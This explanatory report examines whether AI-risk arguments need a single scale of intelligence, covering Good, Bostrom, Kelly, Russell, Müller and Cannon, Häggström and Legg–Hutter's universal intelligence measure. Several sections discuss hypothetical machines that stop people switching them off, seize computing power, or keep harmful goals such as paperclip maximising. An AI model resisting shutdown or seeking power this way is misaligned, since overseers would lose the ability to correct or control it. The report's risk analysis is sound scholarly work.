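# Stating AI risk in terms of capability and effectiveness instead of general intelligence

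## The argument from superhuman intelligence and the objection to a single scale

The best-known argument for worrying about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is that machines will become more intelligent than people, who may then lose the ability to control them. The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, on machines that think more intelligently than their makers. Turing wrote that even if people could keep such machines under control by turning off the power at strategic moments, they ought to feel humbled as a species.

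Critics have disputed nearly every step of this argument, and some dispute the comparison itself. They argue that intelligence consists of many abilities, and that people and machines have different sets of them, so nobody can say what it would mean for a machine to be "more intelligent than people" overall. If these critics are right, a good deal of writing about AI risk relies on a phrase with no clear meaning. There could still be a risk, but someone would have to restate the argument in terms of what machines can and cannot do, and then check how much of it still holds.

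### The argument in four premises

The mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing's, gave the classic statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than any person could, and those machines could design better ones still. Human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

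Good wrote that last claim with the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. He doesn't seem to have thought this a reason for delay, since he opens his abstract by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and an article on Gizmodo describes his reasoning as a simple and elegant proof, but the passage contains no argument that each round of design would be as easy as the one before.

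Half a century later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the term in general use today. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) used that word for any intellect that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program is not a superintelligence, however well it plays, because it does only one thing. Bostrom left open how anyone would build a superintelligence and whether it would be conscious.

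Written out in steps, the argument that grew from this work runs as follows.

1. People will build machines that exceed human intelligence.
2. Those machines will improve themselves, or design better successors, so that the gap grows, perhaps very fast.
3. The machines may have goals that conflict with ours.
4. If they do, people will not be able to stop them.

If all four hold, people may lose control of their own future, and in the worst versions they die out.

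The first premise assumes little more than that the human brain is not the best possible arrangement of matter for thinking. Russell asks what evidence could show that no physical arrangement of atoms outperforms it. The second premise is Good's step, which the philosopher David Chalmers later reformulated using a narrower notion than intelligence.

Russell supports the third by pointing to how engineers build AI systems. They give the machine a fixed objective, but they cannot write down everything people care about, so a capable machine may pursue something its makers never wanted. More intelligence would not correct the objective. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that a system's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goals it can have. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 because it has become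 a better driver.

An obvious objection to the fourth premise is that people can always switch the machine off. Russell answers that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. It would not need any wish to stay alive to do this, because a machine that is off cannot achieve its objective, whatever that is, and a good enough planner will notice this. He compares switching off such a machine to beating AlphaGo, the program that became world champion at the board game Go, just by putting stones on the right squares. In this argument, intelligence is what lets the machine outdesign its makers and later outwit them.

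### Ranking all minds and ranking some pairs

The claim that machines will exceed human intelligence could rest on the assumption that all minds fall on a single scale from less to more intelligent. Height is such a scale, because for any two people, either one is taller or they are the same height.

The claim could also rest on something weaker, dominance. One system dominates another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. Dominance ranks some pairs of systems but not others. Suppose only two domains matter, arithmetic and finding one's way around a city, each scored out of ten.

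| | Arithmetic | Finding the way |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 7 |
| Machine A | 9 | 8 |
| Machine B | 10 | 3 |

Machine A dominates the person because it is better at both tasks, so we can rank them without deciding how much arithmetic matters compared with navigation. Ranking Machine B against the person does require weights, because Machine B is far better at arithmetic and far worse at navigation. With equal weights, Machine B averages 6.5 and the person 6. If navigation counts three times as much as arithmetic, Machine B averages 4.75 and the person 6.5. Both weightings look reasonable, and the scores give no reason to prefer either.

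More generally, a system that dominates another scores higher on every weighted average that gives each domain some weight. If each system is better at something, which one scores higher depends on the weights. So dominance picks out the comparisons that don't depend on anyone's opinion about which abilities matter most. But it becomes harder to achieve as the list of domains gets longer. If arithmetic and navigation were split into two hundred smaller skills, Machine A would probably lose to the person on a few of them, and even one loss would mean it no longer dominated.

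On a close reading, Good's definition is a dominance claim. His machine beats every person at every intellectual activity, so the definition doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) makes this structure explicit in *Superintelligent*. He grades performance separately in each domain, from subhuman through "par-human" up to "strongly superhuman" and "optimal", and counts a system as superintelligent only if it is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. The "optimal" grade covers cases like tic-tac-toe, where no machine can beat a competent person because perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Bostrom's definition is looser, because "virtually all" allows a few exceptions and "of interest" leaves the choice of domains to whoever applies the definition.

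Even so, discussions of AI progress return to a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, collect passages in which Bostrom places current systems below a "human baseline", then imagines machines that reach that baseline, match all of humanity combined, and finally go far beyond it. These levels are points on a single line. They add that talk of explosive growth often relies on the same line. A graph of exponential growth plots some quantity against time, and if minds have no linear order, that quantity can't be intelligence.

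Bostrom recognises that a mind can be better in more than one way. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on his book, summarises the three forms he describes: a system that does what a human mind does but faster, a system made of many smaller minds working together, and a system that can do intellectual work people cannot do in practice. Each would be good at different tasks. Bostrom thinks any one of them could in time produce the others, so indirectly they can all do the same things. He relies on this substantial claim when he treats superintelligence as roughly one outcome.

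### The objection from many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, put the objection most bluntly in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He wrote that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He had in mind graphs like one in Bostrom's book, where intelligence rises along a line from small animals to geniuses. Kelly compares this to measuring sound in decibels, a kind of scale that makes it very easy to imagine intelligence being increased further.

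Kelly's main evidence comes from animals. If intelligence had one dimension, he argues, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale from least to most intelligent, but nobody has evidence of such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other respects. He sees the same pattern in machines. Calculators are already far better than people at arithmetic, and a search engine holds every word of billions of web pages. Kelly would call such systems different from us, not smarter, and he thinks this difference is their main value. His other four claims are that humans do not have general-purpose minds and AIs won't either, that cost will constrain the emulation of human thinking in other media, that the dimensions of intelligence are not infinite, and that intelligence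 is only one factor in progress.

The animal example shows that biologists have no agreed scale of intelligence, but it is weaker evidence that there is nothing to measure. Kelly himself allows that animals might share some general intelligence for which nobody has a metric, and among people there is at least a candidate, the general factor that psychologists extract from scores on many different tests. Even if he is right that there is no single dimension, the further step to "meaningless" looks like a mistake.

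*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, treats the two parts of Kelly's sentence separately. It takes no firm view on whether intelligence has one dimension or many, but it says flatly that Kelly is wrong to think many dimensions would make the comparison meaningless. It argues from dominance, without using the term, and gives an example from baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing, hitting accurately, hitting with power and other skills. Every major league center fielder is far better than the author at each of these, and is therefore a better center fielder, so nobody needs a formula for trading running speed against throwing to compare them.

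A reader's comment under the post raises a fair difficulty. Everyone roughly knows the skills that center field requires, and coaches can measure them, but we probably don't understand the components of intelligence as well. Claiming dominance doesn't require weighting the domains, but it does require listing them, and people will disagree about the list. That disagreement matters less than disagreement about weights, because a machine that was ahead on every seriously proposed list would be dominant whichever list was right.

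This leaves one part of Kelly's objection, his prediction that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions but "no one entity will do all we do better". He gives two reasons. First, engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised machine does. Second, two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can beat any human body at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

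If Kelly's prediction is right, no machine will ever do everything better than people. But for him to predict this, the comparison between machines and people must be meaningful. The point about trade-offs gives a reason to expect a general machine to do worse than specialised machines, but not to expect it to do worse than people, since the trade-offs could start to limit machines only above the human level.

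Princeton CITP draws the milder and more useful conclusion that people and machines may each remain better at some things for a long time, as they are now. If machine intelligence stays multidimensional, machines will pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, so the first premise of the standard argument describes a long process with no single date.

### What "human level" measures

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against the single scale more carefully than Kelly does. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who rejects the usual picture of AI progressing from narrow systems to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. They first object to the middle stage, arguing that "human level" is a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard.

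The human standard for general intelligence shifts because people revise it whenever a machine meets it. Mastery of chess was once considered a pinnacle of human intellect, but it stopped counting once computers achieved it. The standard is also arguably unprincipled because it judges all minds by the habits of one species. People learn languages easily but find it hard to reason about abstract propositions. They also have small working memories, read slowly and forget much of what they learn. A standard based on this pattern rewards what humans happen to be good at. According to the paper, apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody proposes using them as the benchmark.

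The vagueness charge matters most for the argument about risk. Someone might try to remove the vagueness by building a measure of intelligence. They would sort cognitive tasks into types, give each type a weight, score a system on all of them and combine the scores into a single number, perhaps with a rule that gross incompetence at something important lowers the total. This measure, Model X, might give a system an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. The two weightings applied to Machine B above are a small example.

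They think the problem goes deeper than how well Model X measures general intelligence, because it isn't clear to them that general intelligence is a real, unified thing. Picking out objects in a cluttered scene and solving a word puzzle both take very sophisticated processing, but there is no obvious reason to treat the two as amounts of the same thing. Current language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but nobody concludes from this that they have everything an intelligent person has, because the tests may not track the same things in a different kind of system as they do in humans.

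The argument works against any claim to a complete ranking, but it does not apply to cases like Machine A, where Model X and Model Y would give different numbers and the same order. The paper more or less grants this when it says that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrow compared with us "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". So some comparisons come out the same under every reasonable choice of weights, and it is an open question which comparisons between people and future machines will do so.

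They predict that few will. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, making odd mistakes even where it excels. Their example is image classifiers, which researchers can trick into giving a picture an absurd label by altering it in ways no human eye detects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) indicating that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see, which counts against critics who have taken such failures as proof that the classifier never understood anything. People have blind spots too, and nobody treats optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. On this view, a single ridiculous error or brilliant test score is poor evidence of how able a system is overall.

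It's harder to say how long the mixture will last. According to the paper, people will probably keep some advantages for as long as human brains and AI systems have different architectures. But its examples of present AI weaknesses, such as reading everyday visual scenes and performing feats of manual dexterity, may go out of date, and it's not obvious that the remaining human advantages would matter for control. A machine that did everything better than people except fold laundry would not strictly dominate them, but their advantage at folding laundry would do little to help them control it.

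Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI systems may become extremely proficient across a wide range of tasks, but they find it unlikely that a system will outperform people at virtually all of them. They keep a notion of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which becomes more general as the range of goals and environments broadens. They reject only the idea that this capacity can be reduced to one number without arbitrary choices.

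If anything, their view removes a source of reassurance, because without a single scale there may be no "human level" milestone that everyone would see AI pass. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to act just like a human being at some stage before superintelligence might be caught off guard, because that stage may never come. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise worry that too narrow an idea of intelligence could lead people to miss the signs of a highly intelligent system that thinks in unfamiliar ways.

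### The chimpanzee's position

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, thinks the whole dispute is a quibble. In *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* he quotes a parody paper, "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", which applies the critics' reasoning to size. According to the parody, it is unclear what "human-level largeness" means, because it could refer to the height, volume or weight of an average human. Humans vary on all of these, and no single measure of largeness is generally accepted. The parody concludes that any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others.

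The parody works because cranes and cargo ships are clearly larger than people, even though size has many dimensions. But cranes are clearly larger because they exceed people in height, volume and weight together, whereas the question of whether a long, thin wire is larger than a person has no answer. The parody refutes the claim that no machine could clearly exceed us, but leaves open whether AI systems will exceed people on all the relevant dimensions, as cranes do, or only on some, as the wire does.

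Reeves accepts that present AI capabilities are extremely uneven. He proposes to date artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the point at which nobody can identify ways in which AI is dumber, less capable or less able to act than people. He says that point may be hard to find, just as it is hard to name the day on which a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, even though it happens at some point.

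AGI Friday then asks whether an adult human is smarter than a chimpanzee in literally every way, and admits that the answer is no. This seems to be a problem, because it has just defined its threshold as having no weaknesses at all. It responds that the argument never needed the threshold. People can irrigate deserts, wipe out diseases and drive a car on the moon, and the few advantages chimpanzees still have don't change that. AGI Friday locates the danger in an AI acquiring that kind of ability to reshape the world, which it could do while still having some weaknesses.

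A commenter on the essay agrees about the danger but disagrees about how it would look. However skilled AI systems become, the commenter expects them to keep doing some things that are incredibly dumb and bad for the systems themselves. They may learn to work around their weaknesses, much as people turn on the light before walking into a dark room. But a system attempting something very large would still be held up by tasks it handles badly, so the commenter thinks an AI catastrophe would probably be weirder and less smooth than most descriptions of one.

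Russell also uses the chimpanzee to answer Kelly. He agrees that people do not fall into a strict order of intelligence, since they differ in spatial and social intelligence, and that comparing the intelligence of AlphaGo with that of the Google search engine is quite meaningless. He mentions the dominance reply, that a machine could exceed people in every relevant dimension, but considers it a stronger assumption than he needs. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, and short-term memory is an important dimension of intelligence. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would therefore not be smarter than chimpanzees. Russell replies that this is little comfort to chimpanzees, who survive only because humans allow it.

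This reply is stronger than the one from baseball, which relies on a center fielder who is better at everything. Few people on either side expect that of AI soon. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees even though chimpanzees beat them on at least one test. However, Russell's example does not identify which human abilities produce this control, though memory for digits is evidently not one of them. Language, planning and cooperation in large groups are natural candidates. Some of the human advantage must also lie in accumulated tools and institutions, since a lone unarmed person in the forest has no particular power over the chimpanzees who live there. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accordingly frame the question in terms of power instead of intelligence. The analogy is also imperfect because chimpanzees did not design humans, choose their training or have the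 ability to switch them off.

Still, the chimpanzee example is a problem for both sides of the dispute over scales. Even if biologists proved that species cannot be ranked by intelligence, chimpanzees would be no safer, because their prospects depend on what people can do to their forests and on what people want. If people would be in the same position relative to very capable machines, the danger may not depend on a ranking at all.

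## Finding what each premise needs

If the danger does not depend on ranking minds, we should be able to state the argument without the word "intelligence". One way to try this is to remove the word from each of the four premises and ask what a machine would have to be like for that premise to be true.

The claim that machines will improve themselves or design better successors requires a machine that is good at AI research and engineering. It doesn't require skill at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry. The claim that people will not be able to stop such a machine requires other abilities, like predicting what people will do and making plans that work even when people interfere. The opening claim, that people will build machines that exceed human intelligence, only has to establish that people will build a machine with both sets of abilities. The claim that the machine may have goals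 that conflict with ours requires no particular ability, but it fails if becoming good at research and planning always brings good goals.

Removing the word "intelligence" replaces one property with several, and the conclusion follows only if a single machine could have them all. This is easy to miss when the same word appears in every line. For example, if Ann is a good burglar and good people return lost wallets, it doesn't follow that Ann will return one, because "good" means skilled in the first premise and moral in the second. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the argument about AI makes the same mistake.

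### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the argument that superintelligent AI threatens human survival to two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

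Müller and Cannon object that the two premises need different meanings of "intelligence", not that nobody has defined the word. They think each premise is true if read charitably. When Bostrom defined superintelligence, he had in mind something like human thinking, only much more of it, which they call general intelligence. But in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he set out the orthogonality thesis, he took intelligence to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog exposition of his book, also takes him to mean skill at working out means to ends, whether or not the ends are sensible.

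A chess program has limited instrumental intelligence and doesn't consider, as people do, whether winning at chess is worthwhile. A machine that far exceeded people in virtually all domains would presumably also be better at thinking about ethics. The stock example of a dangerous AI is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything within reach, including people, into them. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a generally intelligent machine would keep doing this after thinking it over. Replying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't answer this objection, because the orthogonality thesis would then cover only the instrumental part of the machine's intelligence, and the rest might still lead it to change its goals.

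They are right that Bostrom uses two definitions, but an argument can do that and still hold if the same machine could fit both. In the discussion under *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a post inviting criticism of the paper, they restate their worry as whether one system could be both out of human control and able to have any goals. They doubt it, because they think a mind broad enough to escape human control would be broad enough to rethink its goals.

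A reader in the same discussion objected that most people who worry about AI think only that a superintelligence could be out of control, not that it definitely would be. Müller and Cannon answered that they had meant "definitely", but that the argument perhaps doesn't require it. This helps the argument's defenders, since a conclusion about risk doesn't need certainty in its premises.

### Stepping outside the game

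Could both premises use instrumental intelligence? Müller and Cannon point out that programs already play chess and Go far better than any person but threaten nobody. A chess program has no information about anything beyond the board, not even what the pieces look like. It would have to step outside that "frame" to become dangerous. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagines a chess computer that does so by calculating that it would win more often with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and nobody able to turn it off.

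Müller and Cannon argue that a machine capable of this has more than instrumental intelligence. They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. They think an AI that could do what the general does could also ask whether its goals were worth having, and that it would be arbitrary to draw a line between the two abilities. They imagine a vastly improved Go program, "AlphaGo+++". In the usual story, it can realise that bribing its opponent would help it win and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but apparently not that it is responsible for its actions or that some things matter more than Go.

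The point about frames is good and changes what the premise about control requires. The machine has to be effective across a wide range of environments, because skill at one game, however great, is not enough. But the general in the example never doubts that she wants to win the war. She gives up a battle because that serves this larger aim. Her skill doesn't help her judge whether her side deserves to win, and able generals have fought for terrible causes. The example shows that a capable agent must redefine problems, but not that it must also revise its final goals.

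### Four ways to keep a bad goal

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replied within months that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) says he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. Ethical reasoning can serve one too, since a capable enough paperclip maximiser would write a good philosophy essay if doing so would lead to more paperclips.

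He organises his reply around four explanations of why a superintelligence might keep a bad goal, which Müller and Cannon list and reject.

- (I) It might be unable to reflect on its goals.
- (II) It might be able to reflect on them but not do so.
- (III) It might reflect on them but never revise them.
- (IV) It might revise them but still not act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon reject all four because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström needs only one of the four to be true of the machine.

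He gives up (I) at once, since a machine that beats us in virtually all domains can do whatever thinking we can. This helps Müller and Cannon. He also drops (IV), because AI researchers use "goal" for whatever a system acts to achieve, so a goal it never acts on isn't its goal. This is a matter of definition and doesn't weaken his case, because a machine that kept acting on its old goal would be as dangerous as before.

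He is unsure about (II). A capable machine would think a great deal about its instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to something else. It is less clear whether it would also question its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. People seem to step back and question their ambitions more than other animals do, and extrapolating "wildly" from this, as he puts it, might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more. He thinks the answer may depend on how engineers design the machine.

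Neither side's argument settles this step, but even frequent reflection would help us only if it came early enough. A reader of the post by Müller and Cannon imagines a machine that destroys all life, fills the galaxies with computers devoted to Go, and realizes only 30 million years later that Go doesn't matter.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

That leaves (III), on which Häggström's reply mostly depends. Suppose the paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. Keeping its goal would usually lead to more paperclips than switching, so it tends to keep it. Häggström calls this tendency goal integrity.

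An example shows what this assumes. Suppose the machine will make 10 paperclips today whether or not it changes its goal, and 10 more tomorrow only if it keeps its goal. V₁ is the value it gives an outcome by today's goal, V₂ is the value by tomorrow's goal, and s₁ and s₂ are the states of the world on the two days. An agent that judges the whole future by its present goal adds up V₁(s₁) + V₁(s₂). Keeping the goal scores 20 and switching scores 10, so it keeps the goal. An agent that judges each day by the goal it will have on that day adds up V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) instead. For that agent, tomorrow's missing paperclips don't count against switching, and it might adopt a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

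Häggström allows that a paperclip maximiser would change its own goal in exceptional cases. A more powerful AI might capture it and threaten to destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor finds, unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser would then rewrite its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

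Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, draw on such cases to distinguish two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, more or less any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment, while the weak version requires this in at least one environment. The cases refute only the strong version. They also offer little reassurance, because the new goal is whatever the more powerful party wanted.

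Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more serious challenge in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. In their view, it requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and these no longer include a goal it has dropped. A critic in the online debate on the paper simplifies one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and no longer wants to on the second, so she doesn't neglect a goal she has on either day. The critic answers that she is irrational at the moment she leaves the button unpressed, because she wants the wall blue and knows that it now won't be.

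The critic seems right about someone who wants the wall to be blue, as opposed to someone who wants to paint only while the mood lasts. In the debate, a co-author grants that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons, for instance because developers built it to judge the future by its present values. But the paper denies that we can predict from rationality alone that an AI will preserve its goals.

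So (III) favours Häggström for one kind of agent, but we don't yet know whether real systems will be agents of that kind. Müller and Cannon raise this issue too. They say that people who picture AI as purely instrumental need to go beyond the standard theory of rational choice and explain how their picture applies to the machines engineers are building.

The human evidence has a similar gap. Häggström thinks people change their aims partly because they can't see clearly what their final goals are, if they have any. On his view, a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin comes closer than most of us to the machine's single-mindedness. He may be right about people, but an AI whose makers never wrote a goal into its code might have goals as unclear as ours. Its goals could then change, though not necessarily for the better, and that would make the AI harder to predict.

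### What Häggström leaves open about morality

Häggström also answers the list of thoughts that AlphaGo+++ supposedly can't have. He distinguishes considering a claim from accepting it, and argues that a superintelligence could consider any claim that we can. Whether it would accept the claim depends partly on whether the claim is true, because a more intelligent agent (by which he means one that dominates the other) is less likely to believe falsehoods such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

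He then argues that "killing all humans has negative utility" is false for the Go player, to whom negative utility just means winning fewer games. This looks like his weakest step, because Müller and Cannon explain that they meant utility in Jeremy Bentham's sense of pleasure and pain, so the Go player's goal doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. His better answer is that the machine could agree that killing everyone would reduce the world's pleasure and do it anyway, because it cares only about Go. Müller and Cannon take the orthogonality thesis to imply that an agent cannot consider such matters, but Bostrom claimed only that capability and final goals can vary separately, and said nothing about which moral beliefs an agent can have.

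Häggström thinks moral knowledge would change the machine's behaviour only if three contested philosophical claims hold: objective moral truths exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (his version of moral cognitivism), and any such agent that knows them must act on them (moral internalism). He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it, but admits that if it is true, most of his case fails. He also concedes that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable paperclip goal is possible, which the Tall Order would rule out.

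Müller and Cannon suggest that defenders of the argument could reply that no goal is better than any other. They say "existential risk" would then mean only a risk by the speaker's own ethics, with no way to discuss whose ethics is better. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is sceptical of moral realism but still argues about ethics almost every day.

His conclusion needs only uncertainty about the Tall Order. Suppose someone thinks the Tall Order has a 20% chance of being true and would remove the danger entirely if true, and expects a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is false. The overall risk is then 8%. But the Tall Order might not remove the danger entirely, because a machine that obeyed the true morality might not spare us. Bostrom discusses the case in which morality requires maximising pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to convert all matter, including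 human brains, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure.

Removing the word "intelligence" helps most here. *The Domain of Orthogonality* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality but lack some other faculty needed to grasp moral facts. Müller and Cannon could fairly answer that such an agent is not superintelligent, since people would beat it in an important domain. But the restated premise about control does not require moral insight, so if the machine can outplan us without it, its lack of moral insight does not protect us.

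Moral insight might be inseparable from the dangerous abilities. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, rejects this argument for a moral superintelligence, arguing that it rests on a misreading of the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects on biological grounds that scenarios like the paperclip machine are unrealistic, because evolved intelligence always comes with values, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a fair point against a completely neutral intelligence, but an organism's values mostly serve the organism, so the objection gives little reason to expect a capable machine's values to serve us.

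The premise about goals also has a gap, because the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis modestly, as the claim that great skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goals. This shows that a machine with bad goals could exist, but not that anyone is likely to build one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) presses this point, arguing that we can't just assume superintelligent agents would understand morality or instructions so poorly that they would take a badly worded goal literally. It adds that no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal is nearly bad enough to support the catastrophic story. As Häggström's reply shows, an AI could understand what people want without wanting it, but the premise still needs evidence about what training produces.

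### Saying "capabilities" instead

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, suggests a similar substitution for more practical reasons. When discussing catastrophic risk, she proposes saying "capabilities" or "competence" instead of "intelligence", and "super-competence" or "superhuman capabilities" instead of "superintelligence". In her experience, the word "intelligence" often derails these conversations because people define it differently, or dismiss the risk because intelligence isn't well defined.

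A system can be dangerous without being human, conscious or alive, or having emotions, but many people associate these traits with intelligence. When an AI system does something impressive, critics often reply that it lacks true intelligence or real understanding. Krakovna answers that the risk depends on what the system can do. She also thinks the word suggests the wrong skills, because it makes people think of mathematics before politics, though manipulating and deceiving people may be more relevant to overpowering them. "Intelligence" also has links to harmful ideologies and can sound like a mythical ideal that no actual machine could meet, whereas "competence" makes it easier to specify a level. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, describes another association, an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral.

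Krakovna limits her advice to discussions of catastrophic risk. People who build AI may want it to understand the world, and she thinks it is useful to investigate whether it does. She also expects many capabilities to develop together.

Krakovna's proposal removes the disputes about consciousness and real understanding, but it would not by itself answer Müller and Cannon. "Capable" can change its meaning between premises as easily as "intelligent" can. "Highly capable AI will escape our control" and "highly capable AI can have any goals" may refer to different capabilities, and the restatement fixes this only if it names the tasks the AI can do. Her short version of the argument is that the world is on track to build generally capable systems, and that these are likely to outcompete or overpower people. "Generally capable" plays much the same role here as "generally intelligent" did, and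 the argument still needs a premise about goals.

| Premise | Property it needs | What the substitution gives up |
|---|---|---|
| People will build machines that exceed human intelligence | One system with the particular capabilities that the premises about improvement and control rely on | A single "human level" for machines to pass, and the claim that they will beat people at everything |
| The machines will improve themselves or design better successors | Capability at AI research and engineering, high enough to make the next system better at it too | The assumption that every other ability grows along with this one |
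| The machines may have goals that conflict with ours | No guarantee that these capabilities bring good final goals, and some chance that training produces bad ones that last | The step from "any goal is possible" to "a bad goal is likely", which now needs evidence about real systems |
| People will not be able to stop them | Effectiveness across many environments, including predicting people and planning around attempts to switch the machine off | The shortcut from "smarter than us" to "in control of us", since someone now has to show which capabilities are enough |

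## Choosing a replacement for general intelligence

Writers on AI risk have tried at least four ways of describing what a machine can do without calling it "more intelligent than people". Some define a single score for effectiveness, some compare capabilities domain by domain, some pick out the few capabilities that bring power, and some define AI by its effects on the world.

A good replacement should let us compare machines with people and be measurable before any disaster happens. It also shouldn't bring back the single scale under a new name or make the argument true by definition. These conditions are hard to meet all at once. For example, suppose we test an AI system called System A and a group of human experts on three kinds of work, each scored out of ten.

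| | Research | Persuasion | Repairing machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Human experts | 5 | 5 | 7 |

If research counts for 60% of the total, persuasion for 30% and repair for 10%, System A beats the experts by 6.5 to 5.2. With equal weights, the experts win by 5.7 to 4.7. If persuasion and repair count equally, System A comes out ahead whenever research makes up more than about 47% of the total, but the scores don't determine how much research should count. Neither is better at all three, but System A is much better at research however the scores are weighted, and that may be enough for someone who worries about what machines could do through research.

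### One number for effectiveness

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to find weights that don't depend on anyone's opinion about which abilities matter. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is what this report means by effectiveness.

They model an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will show when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. The environment determines what earns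 a reward, and therefore the goal, so a tester only has to specify the environment.

Their measure adds up an agent's performance over every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is one environment. The sum Σ runs over all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and there are infinitely many of these.
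- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but has low complexity, because a very short program can print it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8 and one of 6 bits has a weight of 1/64.
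- Υ(π) is the resulting score, the agent's "universal intelligence".

The cap on total reward means we don't have to choose how much weight to give later rewards. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much we care about later rewards. With the cap, the way each environment spreads its rewards over time determines that weight.

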